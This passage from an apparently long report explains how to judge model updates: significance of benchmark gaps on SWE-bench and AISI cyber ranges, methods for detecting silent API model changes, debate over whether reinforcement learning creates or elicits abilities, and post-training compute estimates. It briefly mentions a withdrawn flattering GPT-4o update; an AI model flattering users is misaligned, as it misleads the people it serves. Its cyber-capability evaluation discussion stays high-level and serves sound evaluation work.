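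A model may also have seen the answers in training, and testing on private tasks is the best protection against this. The fixes in SWE-bench are public, so an update's newer training data might include them. This is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots because they have the same knowledge cutoff, though post-training data could still have contained some of the fixes.

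Finally, the model may change during the study. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A researcher who used the alias for a few months could have tested two models and reported them as one. Of the nine companies examined, only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

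### SWE-bench: 49.0% against 33.4%

Once the test is fixed, the next step is to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce. The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the test with a fresh sample of tasks. For the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, it is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

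On SWE-bench Verified, the June snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4% of 500 problems, and the October snapshot solved 49.0%. The formula gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for the 15.6-point difference. The difference is therefore about five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests.

This calculation is conservative because it treats the snapshots as if they had been tested on separate random sets of problems. Both were tested on the same 500, so a tester can compare them problem by problem and ignore those that both solved or both failed. If the October snapshot solved everything the June one had, plus 78 more, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the gap is almost ten standard errors. If it lost some of the old solutions while gaining new ones, the standard error is between 1.6 points and the conservative estimate.

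Checking results task by task can also reveal losses that an average hides. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at specific risks caught regressions that overall scores missed.

### Apprentice-level hacking: 36% against 29%

The June snapshot solved four of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level cyber challenges, and the October snapshot solved five. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 18, so the result doesn't show whether the update improved the model's hacking.

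The October snapshot would have had to solve 11 challenges, against the June snapshot's four, to pass the usual test, which requires that chance would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. Comparing the results challenge by challenge lowers the threshold to ten, provided the new snapshot also solved all four that the old one did. If the update made no difference, a challenge that only one snapshot solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the same snapshot would solve all six such challenges only about 3% of the time. A test this small could therefore reliably detect an update only if the update more than doubled the number of challenges solved.

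More attempts at the same 14 challenges would not remove this problem. US AISI and UK AISI note that their error bars mainly reflect the choice of tasks rather than luck in individual runs. Ten attempts per challenge give a better estimate of a model's performance on those 14 challenges, but not of its hacking ability in general.

### Claude Mythos Preview: 6 runs out of 10 against 3

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests models on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, as Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The checkpoint tested then finished 3 of its 10 runs. A later checkpoint finished 6 of 10, according to the institute's *How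 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

The success rate doubled, but there were few runs. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a method for small counts, so the count alone cannot establish a gain. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. A single run can use up to 100 million tokens.

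AISI's other evidence that the later checkpoint was better is also weaker than it sounds. The later checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. But even if the April checkpoint had failed ten attempts at Cooling Tower, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.21. Combining both ranges on the same assumption gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

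The number of steps completed in each run would be more informative than the number of successful runs, because a run that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 5 both count as failures. AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens used, but its post doesn't give separate figures for the two checkpoints. AISI says the later one "delivered stronger cyber results", so a gain is likely, but its size is unclear.

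AISI's larger set of short cyber tasks couldn't show whether the improvement was real. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, so a better model could not have scored higher on them.

### Finding an update that nobody announced

In all three examples, the testers knew that the versions were different. A customer may suspect a change even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's programming interface (API) can return a label called "system_fingerprint" with an answer to identify the configuration that produced it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of this label for six model names over two months. The label changed for every name, including dated snapshots. However, a configuration includes software and hardware as well as weights,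 so a new label doesn't show that OpenAI retrained the model.

Researchers have developed tests that use a model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a batch of answers from a reference, such as the same API a month earlier, with a batch from the API now. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If the model is unchanged, answers should match across the two batches about as often as within each one. To estimate how large a difference in match rates chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between batches and repeat the calculation many times.

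With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarks and quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. In 2024 Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released. Each check cost less than $1.

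The method works poorly if only some requests go to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive test, but it requires a trusted local copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4o.

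A much cheaper approach uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some APIs return. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x", request one token of output and average the log probability of each candidate token. These averages fluctuate slightly even if the model is unchanged, so the method tests whether a shift is larger than randomly shuffling the samples would produce. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the probabilities.

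*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes that requirement. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same first token every time. On some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation determine which one the model picks. Nearly any change to the weights breaks the tie. The method tries many short prompts, keeps five that produce more than one answer, and checks later whether they still do.

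Taking only a few samples of one prompt with two equally likely tokens would cause many false alarms. Three samples from an unchanged model will all match a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³), while ten samples will all match once in 512 tries on average. The researchers take three samples per prompt but average the results over the five prompts.

The table compares the methods on small open models that the researchers had altered. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

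| Method | What it needs from the API | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 paper, which used nine models, and the other rows come from the 2025 paper, which used five, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little. The 2026 paper also found a better setting for model equality testing, with which the method reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Both papers come from the developers of the two cheapest methods.

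Frequent checks also need a much stricter threshold than a single test. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. The 2025 team monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and counted a change only if the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

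Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. When the team asked some of the companies, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details. The tied-prompt method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

These methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it became more or less capable. They can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would make no difference to most users. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a statistical difference and the difference in accuracy on a programming test. A cheap hourly check is most useful for deciding when to rerun the full set of tasks.

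### New weights or a fault in the service?

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The earliest bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

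Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. A configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. The other fault sometimes made the software that selects the most probable tokens drop the best one. This depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

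Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The statistical tests might have missed it too. Cai and colleagues found model equality testing useless when one-fifth of requests were affected, and the routing fault affected a smaller share than that even in its worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to return to it, so two testers running the same check could have got opposite results.

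The pattern of a change can help an outsider identify its cause. New weights normally affect every request, while a fault may affect only some. A fault may also be confined to one platform. At its peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. An outsider could therefore send the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic and Amazon and compare the answers. The old behaviour should also return once engineers fix a fault.

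None of these clues is conclusive, because developers sometimes release new weights to a fraction of users first, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Token probabilities occasionally make the cause clearer. On one endpoint, the 2025 team saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably changed the tokenizer and not the network. Usually, though, the method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware.

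A company could remove much of the doubt by identifying each version of a model with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. The hosting company Replicate already does this, and users can go back to an older version by its hash. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent among the nine developers they examined, and no other way for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. Six of the nine also have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

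## How does further training raise capability, and was the capability already there?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the likely source of the largest gains in the open-weight updates. It works without worked solutions, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and a program can check whether it has. Researchers agree that this training makes models much more reliable, but disagree about whether it also gives them abilities that their base models lacked.

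### How trial and error changes the weights

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's "advantage".
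4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less probable.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

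If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most with the hardest problems, which would require new ability. This is a reason to expect plain reinforcement learning to strengthen what a model can already do occasionally.

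### Longer answers, self-correction and tool use

DeepSeek trained R1 with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, but the model began to check its own work and reconsider its approach.

The algorithm can produce this result without anyone asking for it. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in half of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of the attempts with a check and 20% of those without. Checks will appear in 67% of the successes but only 43% of the failures, so training will make checking more common. Answers will also get longer, because checking takes tokens. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule that GRPO reinforces any feature that is more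 common in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same problem.

Failed attempts also help train the model. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. The imitation method improved faster at first but levelled off. It also copied invalid steps that appeared in successful attempts, while GRPO suppressed such steps because they were more common in failures.

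Tool use can be trained in the same way. The model writes a search query or a command, software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The reward comes at the end. A simulated work environment, such as a copy of a software project with hidden tests, contains a task, the tools for it and a way to check the result. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a method from Meta in which a model revises its code after seeing the result of running it. The method cut the number of samples the model needed by about a factor of ten.

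In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes full solutions, and the developer trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Unlike plain reinforcement learning, this lets the weaker model learn from solutions it would never have found by itself. Simulated environments and distillation probably produced the recent gains in agentic work, such as V4-Flash's between April and July 2026, but developers seldom publish enough to show how much each contributed.

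### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The probability that it succeeds at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, a user who asks once is 12 times as likely to get a correct solution. But the probability of at least one success in 64 attempts rises only from 96% to nearly 100%, so the training has hardly widened the range of problems the model can solve given that many attempts.

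Testers don't know the true success rate, so they run n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible choices contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed 20% success rate directly gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This method underestimates pass@k on average.

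Testers then average the result over all problems in a test, and this average can fall even as single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while average pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In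 one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Some of the base models' successes in mathematics could have been lucky guesses. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model solved 25 of these and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The results for programming were similar, and a guess is much less likely to pass a full set of software tests.

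Some of the base model's correct answers to competition problems were long and reflective, so self-correction did not begin with the reinforcement learning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this finding comes from only two problems. Yue and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where it was a runner-up for best paper.

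*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that after reinforcement learning, models lost access to correct solutions on more questions than they gained it on. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying" useful behaviours that the base model already has. He notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat training on millions of worked examples, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

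Distillation gave a different result when Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a version distilled from R1. The distilled version stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues later combined distillation with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they gave the model teacher solutions to ten problems it rarely solved and ten it had failed in 256 attempts, then continued reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that post-training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

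### Longer training and known pretraining data

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. NVIDIA reports that training for more steps with its Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) method expanded what models could solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation. When a model trains on a mixture of easy and hard problems, most of the early improvement comes on the easy ones. The hard problems add little to the overall score but contribute most to expanding what the model can solve. Long training therefore helps most in unfamiliar subjects where the base model starts out weak.

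Another difficulty is that nobody outside the developer knows what the base model saw in pretraining, so an apparently new skill may be an old one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 as well, by up to 42 points on problems with up to 20 operations.

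In these models, reinforcement learning added ability when the training problems were just beyond what the base model could do reliably. The pretraining data also had to include some relevant examples. When Zhang and colleagues moved the problems into a new setting, reinforcement learning worked if about 1% of the pretraining data used that setting, but not if 0.1% did. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning could not add missing basic skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining, at which point it amounts to mid-training.

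Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small network to apply rules that replace one string of letters with another, one rule at a time. They could inspect every step of its solutions. The harder problems needed more single-rule steps than would fit in 256 tokens, so the model had to combine steps. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data.

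They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. However, it had already solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to simplify one step at a time within the token limit. Raising that limit might have let it solve the harder circuits without reinforcement learning.

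Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only when earlier training had included some two-part examples. This conflicts with a study by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills they already had separately. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger versions and produce expressions with unfamiliar structures.

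In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters to play chess and tracked the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's three most likely moves, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For all but the smallest models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) barely changed.

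Repeated sampling easily finds a step that has a probability just under 5%, but it struggles to find a sequence of such steps. If a solution takes three steps and the model gets each one right 4% of the time, it will succeed about once in 15,600 attempts. Training that raises each step to 60% brings the overall success rate to about 22%. The original model could already produce every step, but in practice the complete solution was out of reach. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows.

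Studies of models' internal activity have not settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found no improvement in how well probes could detect reasoning errors from its internal activity. The two studies measured different things, and the second covers only one small model and one set of school mathematics problems.

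### Do agents gain new abilities?

New ability seems more likely to appear in agentic tasks, because pretraining data probably contains few examples of a model using tools. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 pairs of open base and post-trained models. The researchers gave the base models a light harness, made up of a simple prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. On one set of tool-use tasks, the harness alone raised the average share of the tasks that eight base models solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%.

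The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 128 attempts at each task.

| Outcome | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the post-trained model at about three attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter base model had still not caught up at 128. Oh and colleagues ran the post-trained models with their "thinking" mode turned off, which may have made them look weaker than they are in normal use.

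*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a model to answer questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 before training. It solved five that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability.

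The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions is more convincing. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and failed on only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Most of the improvement came from the model making better use of the information it found, rather than from better searches.

Both papers could be right. Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. In many of the models that Oh and colleagues tested, post-training seems to have made some of the base model's abilities harder to reach. If the same happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning may have made those abilities easier to reach again.

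### What would decide between the two views?

For a real update, testers could start with the tasks that the new snapshot solves and the old one doesn't. They would then run thousands of attempts at those tasks with the old snapshot and the base model, using a harness tuned for each and generous token limits, and check the reasoning for lucky guesses. If the older models still failed, that would be good evidence of new ability. But even zero successes in 1,000 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so the testers should decide in advance how many failed attempts would count as showing that a task is out of reach.

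Outsiders could do much of this with DeepSeek's V4-Flash, because both the April and July versions are open-weight. The developer could also search the pretraining data for similar solutions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests also looking at how the training worked. The paper counts the gain as elicitation if training only made rare successes more common, and as capability creation if training used search, interaction or new information to produce solutions the model could not otherwise have reached. Reinforcement learning can be part of the process that creates a capability.

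### What could a test before release have found?

Thorough elicitation before the first release could reveal an ability that is latent in the base model. If later training creates the ability, only testing the model again after the update could reveal it.

Assessors could also miss a latent ability by testing only the assistant that the developer plans to release. In the WebShop experiment, someone who ran the post-trained Gemma model 128 times would have recorded 44% of the tasks as unsolved, though the base model had solved at least 70% of those unsolved tasks. An update built from that base might make them solvable again, which would look like a new ability to anyone who had tested only the assistant.

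Reliability also matters in its own right. A hacker can keep trying with a model that succeeds 5% of the time. Someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure might have neither the materials for 64 attempts nor any way to tell which set of instructions was correct. For that person, an increase in the success rate from 5% to 60% is a large gain in capability, even if the knowledge was already in the base model.

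## How much computation does an update take?

DeepSeek turned its V3 base into the reasoning model R1-Zero with at most about 2% of the operations it had used for pretraining. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some later models seem to have used much more compute for post-training, in one case about as much as for pretraining. The difference matters for regulation because an update that takes little compute barely raises a model's total training compute, however much the model improves.

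### Operations per token

When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on a token requires the same calculation plus about 4 FLOP per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates an answer and then trains on it. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes 6, so the total is 8 if the developer trains on every answer once. A developer who discards nine answers out of ten uses 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter for each token the model trains on, 20 of them for generation. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, involves a lot of generation even if the developer discards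 nothing, because it needs several answers to every question.

Some models use only part of the network for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, and only the active ones count in these formulas.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1, worked through

Pretraining V3 on its 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly all the figures needed to estimate R1-Zero's training compute. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. Training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million answers. The limit on an answer's length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 tokens after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have produced 211 billion tokens, and training would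 have taken 8 × 37 billion × 211 billion, or 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1.9% of the compute used in pretraining.

Most answers were much shorter. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* put the average at about 4,000 tokens, based on a chart in the paper's first version. At that length, the reinforcement learning took only 0.2% as much computation as pretraining, and doubling the length would keep it below 0.5%. The formula ignores attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimates that attention doubles the computation needed to generate a token with V3 at 4,000 tokens, but that raises the share only to about 0.25%.

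R1, the version DeepSeek released as its main product, also went through supervised fine-tuning on 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Two passes over these examples come to 8.6 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this fine-tuning used 0.06% as much computation as pretraining.

### Chip time gives a larger share

DeepSeek also disclosed how many chip-hours it used. The cost table copied in *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the paper, lists 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, but this is only about 41,000 chip-hours, so it leaves out R1-Zero.

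Epoch AI puts V3's pretraining at 2.66 million chip-hours. R1-Zero therefore took 3.8% as much chip time as pretraining, and all three stages together took 5.5%. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero's share of the chip time was about 20 times its share of the operations.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to generate an answer one token at a time instead of processing a whole passage at once. Chips may also sit idle while the longest answers finish or a program checks the answers. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. An assessor who estimated R1-Zero's compute from chip-hours and assumed the same efficiency as in pretraining would get a figure about 20 times too high.

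Epoch AI's own estimate was further off. Soon after R1's release, it estimated that the reinforcement learning had taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of pretraining. The first version of the paper did not give the number of answers the model wrote at each step, so Epoch AI used the numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This was 128 times the actual number of answers. Epoch AI had warned that this was the least certain part of its calculation. Its cost estimate of $1 million was only about three times the actual cost, because it had also assumed that the chips ran far more efficiently than they did, which partly offset the error. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published before DeepSeek disclosed more details, repeats the 20% figure.

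### How much pretraining is an update worth?

Ten extra points can be easy to gain on one test and hard on another, so Davidson and colleagues compare improvements using the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as an enhancement does.

To find the gain from an update, a researcher plots the scores of several models from one family against the logarithm of their training compute and fits a curve. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a higher score after an update. The researcher finds the point on the curve with that score and reads off its compute, C′. The gain is C′/C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same idea as a shift of the whole curve to the left, since the improved method reaches each score with less compute.

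One of Davidson and colleagues' examples uses a verifier, a model that chooses the best of many proposed solutions to a mathematics problem. With about 200 times as much pretraining compute, the score rose from 52% to 72%. Training the verifier on people's judgements of each reasoning step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, that gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much pretraining compute (200^(8/20)). The extra training used roughly 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, not counting the labour of judging 800,000 steps.

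The survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and most of its evidence comes from models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Most of the enhancements it covered raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute. It took about 0.1% of the compute used for the original training. Toolformer's translation barely improved, although translation software was one of its tools.

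Some enhancements take little compute to train but a lot to use. Generating 100 solutions and having a verifier choose one makes each answer take about 200 times as much compute, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

### Why the gains are hard to add up

Davidson and colleagues often relied on published results from models that were poorly suited to the comparison. PaLM's largest version, for example, had too little training data for its size. A better-trained version would have scored higher, so their estimate of the gain from step-by-step prompting was too high. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain was much smaller.

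A large compute-equivalent gain may also mean that extra pretraining compute does little to raise the score on a particular test. Suppose an update adds 8 points. The gain is 10 if a tenfold increase in pretraining compute also adds 8 points, but 10^(8/2), or 10,000, if it adds only 2. This probably explains some of the survey's strangest figures. Its straight-line method gives a gain of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark for fine-tuning on mathematical text combined with taking the most common of many answers. The survey attributes this figure to a suspected failure of the method.

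The figures also apply only to particular tasks, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique works best. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved it as much as using more than 3,900 times the training computation would have, when people rated how well it followed them, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests. One also cannot simply multiply the gains from several enhancements. Three independent fivefold gains would combine into a 125-fold gain, but Davidson and colleagues expect much less when the enhancements improve the same skill, and they had too little data to measure the overlap.

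Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares how much training compute small versions of GPT-2 (165 million parameters) needed to reach the same prediction error with and without particular improvements. But these were improvements to pretraining, and prediction error is a poor guide to whether a model can finish a programming task.

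### About tenfold for reasoning training

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the curve method to OpenAI's o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

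The estimate depends on guesses about which model came from which. Epoch AI compared the October 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was the first plus reasoning training. The pair was useful because users can turn 3.7's extended thinking on or off. About half the gain remained with it off. An even split of a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from training and another 3.2 from longer thinking, since the two multiply. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the "training" half includes some extra computation when answering.

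The gain is also narrower than a real tenfold increase in pretraining would be. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The weak areas included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics was among the strongest areas, as it was in the open-weight updates.

### Has post-training's share grown?

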